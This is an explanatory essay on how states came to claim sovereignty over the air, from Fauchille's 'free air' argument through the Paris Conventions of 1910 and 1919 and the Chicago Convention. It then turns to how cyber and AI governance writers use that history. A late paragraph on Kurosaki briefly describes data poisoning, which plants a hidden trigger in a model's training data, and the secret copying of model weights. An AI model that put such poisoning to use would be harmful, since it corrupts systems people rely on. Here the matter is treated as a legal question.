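# Airspace sovereignty, freedom of the air and the comparison with compute sovereignty

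## Freedom of the air or state sovereignty: the positions from 1901 to 1914

Between 1901 and 1919, lawyers and governments disputed whether the air above a country was open to everyone or belonged to the state below, and the view that it belonged to the state prevailed. Writers on digital and AI governance now cite that outcome when they argue over who may control data, networks and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems). Sovereignty is a state's supreme legal authority over its territory, including the right to exclude others. Compute sovereignty is a state's control over the compute it depends on, whether through location, ownership or supply.

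During the siege of Paris in 1870, German troops brought down a balloon carrying an Englishman named Worth, and Bismarck at first ordered him shot as a spy. *Right of Innocent Passage* (Macbrayne, 1956) traces the legal dispute over airspace to that order, which implied that whoever controlled the ground also controlled the air above it. The French jurist Ortolan objected that balloonists were like sailors running a blockade, and that a state wishing to close the air had to enforce a blockade physically, not just declare one.

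### Fauchille and the model of the free sea

Paul Fauchille, who edited France's leading journal of international law, made the fullest case for free air in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew. He argued that no one can own the air, because a thing can be owned only if someone can take hold of it and keep it, and the air is too vast and fluid for that. *Freedom of passage for international air services* (Slotemaker, 1932) describes the one exception he allowed. A landowner could build up to 300 metres, the height of the Eiffel Tower, but even there he owned the building and not the air it displaced. Fauchille rejected state sovereignty over the air on similar grounds. Some jurists proposed giving the state as much air as a gun could reach or an eye could see. He answered that both distances vary, and that guns and eyesight help a state keep sovereignty it already has but cannot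 create it.

Supporters of freedom of the air modelled their case on freedom of the sea. In the early seventeenth century the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had argued against Portuguese claims to the ocean in *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea"). He held that property begins with occupation, which means seizing movable things or enclosing immovable ones, and that nobody can do either to the ocean. He added that people need exclusive ownership only of things that common use wears out, and that neither sailing nor fishing exhausts the sea. English (1931), in *Air Freedom*, casts Fauchille as the Grotius of the dispute over the air. Fauchille kept the argument from occupation and also borrowed maritime rules, such as the rule that the law of the flag governs what happens on board.

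The Belgian jurist Ernest Nys argued for complete freedom of the air. In 1902 he told the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists, that the air had the same legal status as the high seas, and that any special right of defence for the state below would bury freedom under protective regulations. Fauchille thought complete freedom unworkable. His draft code of the same year declared the air free but left states a right of self-preservation, which gave them only the powers over flights above them that they needed to prevent espionage, enforce customs and health rules, and defend themselves.

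States would exercise that right mainly through a protective zone, which foreign craft could enter to take off or land, or in an emergency, but could not otherwise travel through. Fauchille first put the zone's ceiling at 1,500 metres because, as Slotemaker explains, nobody in 1901 could take useful photographs from higher up. By 1910 cameras had improved, which was a reason to raise the ceiling, but aircraft needed the room, so he lowered it to 500 metres. To compensate, he let states close the air around sensitive places to any height and exclude foreign military aircraft altogether.

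Critics attacked these exceptions more than the principle. Harold Hazeltine, who lectured on air law in London in 1910, observed that most flying would have to take place inside the zone that Fauchille closed, so Fauchille's school took back much of the freedom it granted. In an earlier article, *The Right of Innocent Passage*, Macbrayne concluded that Fauchille's limitations could restrict flight more than sovereignty would. A sovereign state that admitted harmless traffic at every height would leave pilots freer than a state that claimed no sovereignty over the air but closed the lowest 1,500 metres.

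### Westlake's proposal and the vote of 1906

John Westlake, professor of international law at Cambridge, argued for state sovereignty with a right of passage when the Institute met at Ghent in 1906. He accepted that nobody can possess the air, since air that is in Belgium today may be in France tomorrow, but he said that what matters to a state is the space the air fills. The state's right to protect itself can conflict with the right of others to pass through that space, so lawyers have to decide which right is the rule and which the exception. Westlake made protection the rule because he considered it the more precise right. The Institute had already applied this reasoning to coastal waters, where the state is sovereign but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross without permission as long as they do no harm.

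He departed from the maritime model by setting no upper limit on the state's right. A ship becomes less dangerous to the coast as it sails away, whereas an object dropped from a balloon strikes harder the higher the balloon is. Air resistance limits this effect, but height does not make the people below safe.

Westlake lost, though accounts of the vote differ. Macbrayne's thesis states that Westlake's theory was defeated by 10 votes to 6. *The International Law of Aerial Space* (1912), an article in the American Journal of International Law, reports that Fauchille's principle passed by 14 to 9 and that Westlake's own article received three votes. The figures may come from different ballots. The 1912 article was written much closer to the event and cites the Institute's yearbook, so its numbers are probably more reliable. It adds that Westlake's text had since won wide support.

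The Institute's 1906 rules covered wireless telegraphy as well as balloons. They allowed each state to block radio waves above its territory, at whatever height it found useful, to the degree its security required.

### The case for sovereignty without passage

A third group thought that Westlake had conceded too much. Its main writers were Hazeltine, the Dutch jurist Johanna Lycklama à Nijeholt and Sir Erle Richards, who lectured at Oxford in 1912. Lycklama à Nijeholt argued that a state's territory must have a third dimension because human beings do not live on a flat plane. If the territory stopped at the surface of the soil, she reasoned, the land would be worthless and the state could not function. The group held that coastal waters, by contrast, are useful to a state but not essential, so the right of passage through them does not justify a right of passage overhead.

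Richards based the case for state sovereignty on gravity. Anything that flies may fall on someone's territory, so nobody can use the air independently of the ground. A shipwreck harms those who entrusted themselves or their goods to the ship, while a wrecked airship falls on people who had no part in the voyage. These writers also pointed to deliberate threats. English notes that if the air were wholly free, a state could not stop a foreign fleet from crossing its territory with bombs or cameras. Customs, immigration and health controls also depended on knowing who was arriving by air.

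Hazeltine objected to innocent passage partly because he thought it premature. International law might one day recognise such a right, he thought, but nobody yet understood what aviation would do, and states should proceed gradually by granting one another access through treaties. He expected self-interest to make them generous, as it had with railways and motor traffic. He also drew on existing practice, since several legal systems already treated a landowner's rights as extending up to the heavens, and a state could hardly grant its citizens rights in a space where it had no authority. One of his examples was an ordinance of Kissimmee, Florida. According to Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, the town in 1908 claimed legal control of the air to a height of twenty miles and recommended buying an aeroplane to enforce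 it.

That ordinance bears on a weakness in the case for sovereignty, which was that states could not yet control the air. The American lawyer Arthur Kuhn held that the sea was free because no state could control it effectively, and he predicted in 1910 that states would be able to control the air above them once aviation was established. Vaillot (2023), in *Ein globalgeschichtlicher Essay zur Lufthoheit*, an essay on the origins of air sovereignty, points out that governments at the time could not intercept aircraft or even locate them, and could exercise authority only after a landing. Fauchille's claim that no state could occupy the air was therefore fairly accurate for his own time. His opponents replied that sovereignty had never required continuous presence, and that a state could rule a desert if it was able to keep order there and repel attack.

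### Six variants and the distance between them

In 1913 a committee of the International Law Association sorted the opinions into three versions of freedom of the air and three of state sovereignty. The examples below follow English's account.

| Variant | What the state below may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom without restriction | Nothing | Nys |
| Freedom with special rights for the state | Protect itself, at any height | Meili; the Institute's 1906 rules |
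| Freedom above a territorial zone | Use protective powers within the zone | Fauchille, Mérignhac |
| Sovereignty up to a fixed height | Rule fully below the limit and not at all above it | Von Holtzendorff (1,000 metres), von Bar (50 or 60 metres) |
| Sovereignty with innocent passage | Rule at any height, but admit harmless craft | Westlake, Meurer |
| Sovereignty without restriction | Admit or exclude anyone, subject only to treaties | Lycklama à Nijeholt, Hazeltine |

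Some jurists do not fit neatly into one row. Fauchille himself fits the third imperfectly, since some of the protective powers he gave states had no upper limit. Sand and colleagues place the Swiss jurist Friedrich Meili among the believers in absolute freedom, although English quotes him reserving to each state whatever it needed for its own preservation.

In practice, the moderates on both sides would have admitted a foreign balloon on a harmless journey and turned away one that was photographing a fortress. In 1910 Fauchille told governments that they could accept free navigation whichever theory they based it on. In 1911 the Institute replaced "the air is free" with a statement that international air navigation is free, subject to security measures by the states below. Slotemaker reads the new wording as a compromise, because a state can allow free navigation while remaining sovereign.

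The remaining difference between the two positions was the burden of proof. If the air was free, a state that stopped a balloon had to show that its safety required this, whereas under state sovereignty the balloonist had to show a right to be there. The Dutch delegate van der Linden raised this point against Fauchille at the Paris conference of 1910, and Slotemaker likewise expected air traffic to fare better under limits on freedom than under concessions from a sovereign. The difference would hardly matter for most flights, but it would matter a great deal when a government was suspicious and had no evidence.

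### The German balloons and the Paris conference of 1910

At least ten German balloons landed in France in 1908, carrying more than 25 aviators, most of them German officers, according to Sand and colleagues. Vaillot finds that the French press counted several dozen and wrote of an invasion. Suspicion of the flights had some basis, since German military records show that the general staff benefited from information brought back by pilots who had supposedly drifted off course or were touring.

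France used customs law against foreign balloons, as Russia had in 1904. In March 1909 Georges Clemenceau, the prime minister, ordered local officials to detain foreign balloons until the crew had paid duty, to take the pilots' names and military ranks, and to find out whether the flight had a purely scientific purpose. The duties applied to each component, from the rope to the wicker, at rates meant to deter. The crew of a balloon that landed near Longwy in August 1909 had to pay 500 francs, and the police kept the camera and plates. France could do this without settling who controlled the air, because it acted only after a balloon had landed.

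Seeking a more durable agreement, the French government invited the European powers to Paris, where delegates of nineteen states met from 18 May to 29 June 1910. The organisers left sovereignty off the original questionnaire, and it was added only as a supplementary question. France proposed Fauchille's formula that air navigation is free, subject to each state's right to protect itself. Germany, which led the world in airships, submitted a full draft treaty. Under it, the parties would admit one another's aircraft, restrict them only for security or to protect people and property, and treat them no worse than their own. Britain rejected any rule limiting a state's right to set the conditions of flight above its territory. It was willing to offer foreign aircraft reasonable facilities, but only as a courtesy.

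The delegates completed nearly all of a convention of 55 articles and three annexes, covering the nationality and registration of aircraft, certificates, traffic rules, and cameras and radio equipment on board. They also accepted that a state may close certain zones to flight and reserve domestic traffic for its own aircraft, and that international airlines need the consent of the states concerned. They did not write Articles 19 and 20, on how far a state could restrict the aircraft of the other parties. On 29 June the British delegation asked for an adjournment. Later histories say that the conference never met again, but The Spectator's *The Laws of the Air* (1910) describes a sitting on 29 November at which the British ambassador moved to adjourn indefinitely, and Slotemaker also mentions a November meeting.

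Why the talks failed is still disputed. John Cobb Cooper (1952), in *The International Air Navigation Conference, Paris 1910*, rejected the common view that they broke down over freedom of the air and sovereignty. In his account, quoted by Macbrayne and summarised by Sand and colleagues, the delegates already treated the usable air above a state as part of its territory. They disagreed on the political question of whether a state had to apply the same restrictions to its own aircraft as to those of the other parties. They also left one legal point open, the rights of private landowners in the air, but Cooper thought a compromise on it was within reach.

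A secret British report written after the adjournment contradicts Cooper. In it, a sub-committee told the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on strategy, that the conference had broken down "technically" over rules for admitting foreign aircraft, but in practice over the principle of sovereignty. The report attributes to the German delegates the theory that the air is free to all. Vaillot also attributes the breakdown to disagreement over the legal status of the air. *The Paris Convention of 1910*, a history by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, repeats Cooper's explanation but also lists sovereignty and innocent passage among the points on which states could not agree.

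Cooper's reading fits the texts better. Closed zones and consent for airlines make little sense unless the state below has authority over the air, and the German draft gave rights only to countries that signed it. But the reading has less independent support than it seems, because Macbrayne wrote on the subject for a seminar that Cooper set at McGill University, and Sand and colleagues were postgraduates at the same institute. The British report is good evidence of what the British government believed was at stake. The equal treatment clause would have prevented Britain from excluding German airships while its own aircraft flew, at a time when Lord Montagu was telling the House of Lords that Germany had as many airships as all other states combined. Britain could therefore regard the clause as a surrender of its sovereignty even if it conceded nothing about sovereignty in theory.

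According to the same report, British officials then began drafting a bill to put their principle into law, partly to strengthen their delegates' resolve if the talks resumed, and partly to encourage smaller states that agreed with Britain but were under pressure to accept the freedom of the air.

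## How sovereignty won and what states then had to negotiate

That bill never became law. It had 28 clauses, some of them contentious, and the government could not find time for it in Parliament. Ministers turned to a shorter measure in 1911, after aeroplanes had endangered crowds at the University Boat Race and at a flying meeting in Hendon, and after an accident in Paris had killed the French minister of war. The Aerial Navigation Act 1911 allowed a Secretary of State to forbid flying over particular areas to protect the public. The penalty was six months in prison, a fine of £200 or both. The Act gave no power to restrict flights for national defence.

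German airships soon made that gap look serious. In June 1912 the Zeppelin *Victoria Luise* crossed the Netherlands uninvited and passed over several Dutch defence works at 300 feet. In September the *Hansa* flew to Copenhagen while a British cruiser squadron was visiting. The Admiralty also believed that a foreign airship had passed after dark over Sheerness, where the navy had a dockyard. British officials feared that aircraft would spy on defences in peacetime and bomb dockyards and magazines as the first act of a war.

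The Aerial Navigation Act 1913 extended the government's power to close areas, allowing it to do so for "the defence or safety of the realm", and those areas could include the entire coastline. The government could also decide where aircraft from abroad had to land, and officers could fire on an aircraft that ignored a warning signal. The Committee of Imperial Defence took the firing power from an 1876 customs law that let government vessels fire at a ship that refused to stop.

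Hansard (1913), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the war secretary, Colonel Seely, assured the Commons on 10 February that the bill was not aimed at any foreign power's aircraft. He spoke of "mischievous persons" hovering over combustible stores. A week earlier, as chairman, he had signed the secret report that asked for the bill, and most of the flights it listed as grounds for urgency were German. The rules that followed in March named no country, but they affected Germany most because they were stricter for airships than for aeroplanes. According to Airminded's *Wednesday, 5 March 1913*, a post on an aviation history blog, an airship pilot needed a permit before entering Britain, while an aeroplane pilot only had to give 18 hours' notice.

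Other governments were doing the same. Macbrayne lists pre-war air laws or decrees in France, several German states and Austria-Hungary. Russia closed its border with Germany to aircraft in December 1912, and a French decree of October 1913 made it possible to close the whole country. In July 1913, France and Germany exchanged letters setting entry conditions for each other's aircraft, with separate rules for military and civil craft. Sand and colleagues regard those letters as an implicit recognition of sovereignty, since each government agreed to terms on which the other could admit its aircraft.

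### What the war changed

When the First World War began, both belligerent and neutral states closed their airspace. The Netherlands prohibited foreign flights on 3 August 1914, and Switzerland announced a ban five days later. Dutch and Swiss forces fired on aircraft that crossed their borders and brought some down.

In November 1914 British aircraft flew over Swiss territory on their way to attack Friedrichshafen, where Germany built Zeppelins. The British government apologised but added that its apology did not recognise any sovereignty over the air. The Swiss replied that international law set no limit to sovereignty over the air, and that Switzerland claimed it in full. Slotemaker thinks that Britain was unwilling to concede a right that it had adopted at home but that international law had not yet accepted.

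The main European powers had passed their airspace laws before the war began, so the dates do not support the common view that sovereignty won because of the war. Wartime closures are also weaker evidence for sovereignty than they seem, because Fauchille's doctrine would have permitted many of them under the right of self-preservation. The war did turn a set of national laws into a general practice, because neutral countries enforced their claim against much stronger belligerents, which mostly accepted it.

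Governments claimed sovereignty over the air before they could control it. Britain passed its 1913 Act well before it had the means to enforce it. Sand and colleagues put its military aircraft at twelve in 1914 (a footnote gives some 150 machines) and at 22,000 by the end of the war. But by 1913 foreigners had become able to intrude. The Times argued that February, in a leading article quoted in Airminded's *Wednesday, 12 February 1913*, that British sovereignty had always reached the sky, and that nobody had needed to say so while nobody could challenge it. Fear for security best explains why states made the claim when they did, and better aircraft and guns, followed by four years of war, explain why it held.

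### The Paris Convention of 1919

A commission of twelve Allied delegations at the Paris Peace Conference wrote the first general treaty on air navigation. Germany, which had pressed hardest in 1910 for a mutual right of entry, had no seat. The Americans proposed the principle of sovereignty at the start, and the British asked for as much freedom of traffic as security allowed. Slotemaker explains that Britain had changed sides because it now hoped to lead civil aviation and use it to bind the empire together.

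In Article 1 the parties "recognise that every Power has complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, including its colonies and territorial waters. "Every Power" covers countries that never joined, and "recognise" implies that their sovereignty already existed. Under the narrower Article 2, each party undertakes to grant the other parties' aircraft innocent passage in peacetime, provided that they observe the treaty's conditions. A state that left the treaty would therefore keep its sovereignty but lose its right of passage.

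The treaty also dealt with equal treatment, which had divided the delegates in 1910. A party could close areas for military reasons or public safety, but it had to publish them in advance and close them to its own private aircraft too. Britain now accepted this. The safeguard was weak, since a government willing to ground its own private aircraft could close as much airspace as it liked. Sand and colleagues report that Italy prohibited flight along its entire north-western, northern and north-eastern frontiers shortly before the Second World War.

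Membership mattered even more because Article 5 forbade the parties to admit aircraft from non-member states without special, temporary authorisation. Slotemaker saw the article as aimed at the defeated countries. The neutral states refused to join on these terms because they wanted air links with Germany. The peace treaties gave the Allies free passage over their former enemies' territory until January 1923, so Germany had to admit aircraft from countries that had agreed to exclude its own. The parties softened Article 5 with an amendment that took effect in 1926.

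The treaty gave each aircraft a single nationality, that of the state that registered it. A state could register only aircraft owned entirely by its own nationals. A company qualified if its chairman and at least two-thirds of its directors were nationals and it met the other conditions of that state's law. Foreign investors therefore could not obtain another country's flying rights just by registering an aircraft there.

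Accounts differ on how many states signed. ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention* gives 27 out of 38, all on 13 October 1919. Slotemaker counts 26 of the 32 Allied and Associated Powers at first and three more later. The preamble names 27 states, but fewer than twenty signatures appear under one published text, and the treaty stayed open for signature until April 1920. The figure of 27 is therefore probably the number of states named in the treaty, not the number that signed on the first day. The treaty came into force in July 1922 with fourteen ratifications, seven of them from Britain, its dominions and India. In 1940 it had 33 parties.

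### The dispute over airlines

Article 15 allowed any aircraft of a member state to cross another member's territory without landing, on a route fixed by the state it was crossing. Its third paragraph made "international airways" subject to the consent of the states flown over. The first draft said "airlines", but the British delegates feared that this would tie pilots to narrow routes, and the word was changed to satisfy them. They later argued that an airway was only a path on a map, so once a state had approved it, any member's airline could use it. But most governments held that every regular service needed their permission.

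The drafters had probably intended a more liberal rule than most governments applied. Slotemaker found an explanation in their minutes that the right to cross without landing applied to regular services as well as single flights. States nevertheless used the third paragraph to bargain. Some demanded a share of an airline's revenue, free carriage of mail, or a joint service with their own national company. Others asked for favours on a different route or on matters unrelated to aviation.

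In June 1929 delegates from 43 countries, including non-members, met to settle the point. They voted 27 to 4 for prior authorisation over freedom, with the United States, the British Empire, the Netherlands and Sweden opposed. The new text allowed a state to require permission for any regular service, "with or without landing". The delegates also rejected a British proposal that states could refuse only on reasonable grounds, but then unanimously adopted the same idea as a recommendation. Fauchille had wanted the state to bear the burden of proof, but the binding text put it on the foreign airline, which had to obtain consent that the state could refuse without justifying its decision.

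States gave up more control over technical matters. The treaty created an International Commission for Air Navigation, which could amend the annexes on airworthiness, pilots' licences, signals and traffic rules by three-quarters of the possible votes. Its amendments bound every party without a fresh ratification, whereas changes to the main articles needed the formal consent of each state. The original voting formula guaranteed a combined majority to the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. With twenty other members, for example, each of the five would have had five votes, making 25 against 20. Spain refused to ratify because it would have had fewer votes than France or Italy, and in 1926 it sponsored a rival Ibero-American convention with equal votes. The parties agreed in 1929 to abolish the five powers' extra votes.

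### Chicago and the freedoms of the air

The Chicago Convention, signed on 7 December 1944, replaced the Paris treaty and repeated its first article almost word for word, but it dropped the phrase "innocent passage". Macbrayne notes that Stephen Latchford had urged this change in the US State Department's bulletin a few months earlier, arguing that states should say plainly what they were granting.

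The new treaty set different rules for scheduled and non-scheduled international flights. Under Article 5, non-scheduled flights may cross another member's territory, or stop there for purposes such as refuelling, without prior permission, though that state may require them to land. Under Article 6, scheduled international services need a member state's permission to fly over or into its territory. Most commercial flights now come under Article 6. Pilotless aircraft and state aircraft, such as military ones, need special authorisation.

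The American delegation had proposed that states go much further, granting one another's airlines broad traffic rights in advance and letting the airlines decide how many flights to run. American factories had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft during the war, while Britain had concentrated on bombers and fighters, so open competition would have heavily favoured American airlines. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and flights. Other governments also feared that their airlines would have no chance to develop.

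The delegates could not agree on this, but they did define the rights under discussion. These became known as the freedoms of the air, although each is a permission that one sovereign state grants to another:

| Freedom | What an airline of state A may do |
|---|---|
| First | Fly across the granting state without landing |
| Second | Land there to refuel or for repairs, but not to pick up or set down traffic |
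| Third | Carry passengers, mail and cargo from A to the granting state |
| Fourth | Carry them from the granting state back to A |
| Fifth | Carry them between the granting state and a third country |

The conference put the first two freedoms into the International Air Services Transit Agreement and all five into a Transport Agreement. Few states accepted the Transport Agreement, and the United States announced its withdrawal in 1946. Many more accepted the Transit Agreement, and Stewart (2021) finds in *Freedom of overflight* that most states now use it to exchange overflight rights.

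States came to negotiate commercial rights bilaterally, so a country that wanted access to fifty others might need fifty agreements. The United States and Britain set the pattern at Bermuda in February 1946 with an agreement that listed the routes each side's airlines could fly and let the airlines choose the number of flights, subject to later review. Both governments had to approve fares. These terms gave the Americans much of the flexibility they wanted and the British a means of control.

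The Chicago Convention also founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which became a specialised agency of the United Nations and has 193 member states (ICAO, 2019). ICAO sets standards for safety, security and air navigation. Its council adopts the technical standards, but a state that does not follow a standard can notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO does not distribute traffic rights. Pilots and controllers can therefore work to largely common rules even where two governments have not agreed to let each other's airlines in.

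### One flight under three rules

Suppose an airline from state A wants to run a daily passenger service over state B to an airport in state C. All three states are at peace and are parties to whichever treaty applies.

| | What B may refuse | What C may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fauchille's rule | Passage through the protective zone or over closed places, and other flights only where its safety requires | Probably the use of its airports, but not the air route to them |
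| Paris, 1919 | A regular service, on the reading that most states adopted | A regular service, but not a single harmless flight |
| Chicago, 1944 | Any scheduled service, unless B has granted transit rights | Any scheduled service, unless C has granted traffic rights |

C's position under Fauchille's rule is partly an inference. His protective zone was open to aircraft coming in to land, but his doctrine concerned the air, and C was still sovereign on the ground. The doctrine did not oblige C to provide an airport or let a foreign company sell tickets, so free air would have helped the airline mainly in its dealings with B.

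Under the 1919 text, B could not turn away a one-off harmless flight that kept to the prescribed route and avoided prohibited areas. C had to open its public aerodromes to that aircraft at the same charges as for C's own aircraft. But B could demand prior authorisation for the daily service even if the aircraft did not land, as the 1929 amendment confirmed. If A had stayed outside the treaty, the original Article 5 would have obliged B and C to keep A's aircraft out unless they gave special and temporary permission.

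Under the 1944 rules, if A and B both belong to the Transit Agreement, B must let the service through, although it can prescribe the route and charge for navigation services. Otherwise, A has to negotiate with B. A also needs the third and fourth freedoms from C for the airline to carry passengers in both directions. If the airline wanted to stop in B and sell seats from there to C, it would need fifth-freedom rights from B and C, and either country could refuse in order to protect its own airline.

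A country's power to bargain over its airspace depends largely on its location. An airline can fly round a small country at little cost, but the shortest routes between western Europe and Japan cross Siberia. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia joined the Transit Agreement, and for decades European airlines paid for permission to use those routes.

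## What writers on digital and AI governance take from air law

Later writers draw three rival lessons from this history. Some hold that states extend their sovereignty over any new domain once they can control it. Others hold that states write separate rules for each domain, so the outcome in the air doesn't determine the outcome in other domains. A third group focuses mainly on how states that guarded their airspace still agreed on common safety rules. Most of the writers discussed below write about cyberspace. A few write about AI, and none of them bases an argument about compute on the events of 1901 to 1919.

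### Sovereignty follows control

In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2009), the US Air Force lawyer Franzese makes the fullest case for the lesson about control. He compares how states came to treat the sea, the air and outer space, and asks what this implies for cyberspace. He uses the Pentagon's definition of cyberspace, which covers the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems and the processors inside them. Data centres fit that definition, but he does not discuss compute as a resource in its own right.

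Franzese was answering two groups who placed cyberspace outside the sovereignty of any single state, including followers of John Perry Barlow, who told governments in 1996 that they had no sovereignty there. Franzese replied that cyberspace runs on equipment in some state's territory, that online business depends on law, and that what people send over networks has effects in the physical world. French courts, for example, applied French law to a foreign website, accessible from France, that sold Nazi memorabilia.

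The other group, which included the drafters of some US government strategies, called cyberspace a global commons, an area that no state may own and all may use. Franzese found five features common to the high seas, outer space and Antarctica: a treaty, a list of permitted and forbidden uses, definable boundaries, an agreement not to press claims of sovereignty, and an area too large for any single state to control. He used these features as a test and concluded that cyberspace did not meet it. The test is too strict, because by his own account freedom of the high seas was a respected legal principle by the start of the nineteenth century, long before the treaties he cites.

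He drew five insights from the three older domains:

1. Sovereignty in a new domain needs an international regime, meaning shared principles, norms, rules and procedures. A state's claim depends on recognition by other states. For the air, the Chicago Convention and ICAO supply the rules and procedures.
2. State interests eventually prevail over utopian ideals. People argued for keeping each domain free of sovereign control, and trade and national security decided how much of it stayed free.
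3. State practice shapes the law. Neutral countries refused overflight during the First World War, and their refusals helped to establish sovereignty over the air. In 2009 states rarely said that a cyberattack had violated their sovereignty, so they were building no comparable practice.
4. States must be able to identify who is acting. Aircraft have registration marks and transponders, whereas investigators can often trace a cyberattack to a country and an internet provider but not to a person.
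5. States must be able to exert control, which means guarding a border and responding when someone violates it.

Franzese's main evidence that control matters is outer space. In the late 1950s some lawyers claimed that sovereignty extended upwards without limit. This was absurd, since the moon would have passed from one country's territory to the next as the earth turned. The Soviet Union and the United States launched satellites without asking permission, and no state protested. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 then barred national claims. Eight equatorial countries still claimed the orbit 22,300 miles above them in 1976, but other states rejected the claim. Franzese thinks that states gave up sovereignty in space largely because none of them could exert control there, and he expects the rules to change if that changes.

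The history of the air fits this explanation only in part. Governments claimed their airspace before they could police it, so control of the air itself cannot have been a precondition. They did control the ground, where balloons had to land, whereas a satellite can cross a country for years without coming down. Kenny, in *Cyber operations and the application of rights inherent in sovereignty*, instead argues that states treated the two differently because they had security and commercial interests in the airspace, while similar interests in outer space were less apparent to them when the space age began. Both explanations fit the same few events, so the contrast between air and outer space cannot show that control decides the outcome.

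Franzese also thought that states would have to act to establish sovereignty over cyberspace. He suggested technical means, such as requiring an identity card or biometric scan to reach foreign websites and inspecting traffic where it enters a country. He thought the greatest obstacle was that powerful states might not want sovereignty there. An open internet helped the United States spread its ideas, and both the United States and China benefited from being free to operate in other countries' networks.

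The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by nineteen experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, also supports state sovereignty, but bases it on the territory where the equipment stands. *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (Krishnamurthy 2025) quotes its position that states have sovereign authority over the cyber infrastructure, people and cyber activities in their territory. This position rules out treating cyberspace as a whole as a global commons. *Territorial Sovereignty and Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Heintschel von Heinegg 2013) had argued that calling cyberspace a commons changes little, because states keep their authority over parts of it either way.

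This reasoning makes the analogy with the air less necessary. Before 1919, jurists had to decide whether a state's sovereignty extended to the air above its land. A server stands on the land itself, so the state can govern it without extending its sovereignty.

China's National Cyberspace Security Strategy of 2016 places cyberspace alongside land, sea, air and outer space, and declares that national sovereignty has extended into it. The comparison with these domains only weakly supports that claim, because states have renounced sovereignty over outer space and the high seas. However, Franzese cites testimony to a US commission in 2008 that a growing number of Chinese authors believed China's sovereignty extended through outer space, on the ground that there is no accepted definition of where airspace ends.

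At least one essay on AI in general gives a similar sequence, though it is a poor source. *Algorithmic Sovereignty and Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was posted on the forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected it under a rule against text that relies on language models. The essay describes sovereignty spreading to airspace, the sea and cyberspace, and puts "algorithmic sovereignty" next, defined as the real capacity to control the automated systems on which a society depends. A government cannot acquire the capacity to run its own AI systems by signing a treaty, whereas the Paris Convention recognised a legal right to exclude others, which a state can hold without owning any aircraft.

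### Separate rules for separate domains

In *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), Corn and Taylor stressed the differences between domains. Both were lawyers with careers in the US Department of Defense, and one was then the senior legal officer at US Cyber Command. They asked whether a state breaks international law if it enters another state's networks without permission but does little damage. International law forbids the use of force and coercive intervention, such as altering the votes in another country's election, but most cyber operations involve neither. Corn and Taylor argued that sovereignty does not fill this gap, because it is a principle from which states develop rules, not a rule that a state can break.

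Their evidence is that existing rules differ between space, sea and air. Any state may put a satellite above another country. Ships may often pass through foreign coastal waters without consent, but aircraft need consent to enter foreign airspace, apart from exceptions such as self-defence. They reasoned that a universal rule of sovereignty would not have produced such different regimes, so states still have to settle what sovereignty requires in cyberspace. They also worried that a strict rule could prevent a state from disabling servers that the terrorist group ISIS used in a third country.

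Phil Spector, a member of one of the Manual's expert groups, used air law to reach the opposite conclusion. His *In Defense of Sovereignty, in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* (2017) points out that the Chicago Convention forbids state aircraft to fly over another country without authorisation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that unarmed American flights over Nicaragua had infringed that country's sovereignty, and it did not rely on the ban on force for that finding. A state can therefore violate sovereignty without using force. Spector added that a state also does so when its police officers cross a border without consent merely to question someone.

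Schmitt and Vihul, the Manual's editors, argued in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017) that one rule lies behind the prohibitions on trespass by aircraft, unauthorised activity in coastal waters and radioactive pollution of another state's airspace. Corn and Taylor seemed to them to treat these as separate prohibitions. The experts who wrote the Manual agreed that a remote operation breaks the rule if it causes physical damage, leaves equipment needing physical repair, or interferes with functions that belong to government, such as elections or tax collection. They disagreed about lesser effects.

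Corn and Taylor replied in *Concluding Observations on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017) that their critics drew on "very different domains" and had not shown that states follow such a rule in cyberspace.

Spector's example shows that sovereignty can forbid a peaceful intrusion, but not that general sovereignty was enough to settle the matter in the air. The jurists who voted for free air in 1906 accepted that states were sovereign on land, and the question stayed open until states decided it. This supports Corn and Taylor's view that states have to work out the rules for each domain, although the word "recognise" in the Paris Convention suggests that its parties thought they were applying an old rule. Kenny thinks the dispute matters less than it seems, because both sides accept that states must still determine what sovereignty forbids in cyberspace.

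AI gives some states a reason to change sides. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) takes the same dispute into AI, though it does not mention air law. Its definition of AI sovereignty includes compute, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model). Kurosaki describes a trade-off in which a strict rule protects a state's networks from foreign intrusion but also restricts its own spying abroad.

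| Position on cyber operations | Main holders | What breaks the law | Secret copying of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict sovereignty | France, the African Union | Any unauthorised access by a state | Unlawful |
| Effects-based sovereignty | The Tallinn Manual, Japan, most Western states | Damage, loss of functionality, or interference with governmental functions | Probably lawful, since the system still works |
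| No established rule of sovereignty | Britain | Force or coercive intervention | Probably lawful, since nobody is coerced |

The United States has avoided saying whether sovereignty is a rule. That silence benefits its intelligence agencies, but the country also has the most valuable models to protect. In 2025 it briefly controlled the export of advanced model weights on national security grounds. Kurosaki argues that such policies treat theft of the weights as wrongful, while the American legal position provides no clear basis for calling it wrongful. He makes a similar point about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that a model behaves normally until something triggers a hidden fault. The victim may be unable to prove any harm for months or years, so a test based on effects gives little protection at the time of the intrusion.

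Britain moved from restriction towards free air traffic between 1910 and 1919, once it hoped to lead civil aviation. Kurosaki describes the opposite pressure on states that want freedom to operate abroad but have more and more to protect at home. He thinks customary law is moving towards the strict rule. The position of the African Union, which represents 55 states, supports his view, and according to *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), that position covers even spying that does no damage. But changing interests change the law only when states act on them. As Kurosaki acknowledges, the United States can still respond to theft with sanctions and indictments, although these do not amount to a shared finding that the intrusion was unlawful.

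His argument also covers only part of compute sovereignty. It concerns secret entry into AI systems, and a strict rule against such entry would not help a country that has no chips or data centres to protect.

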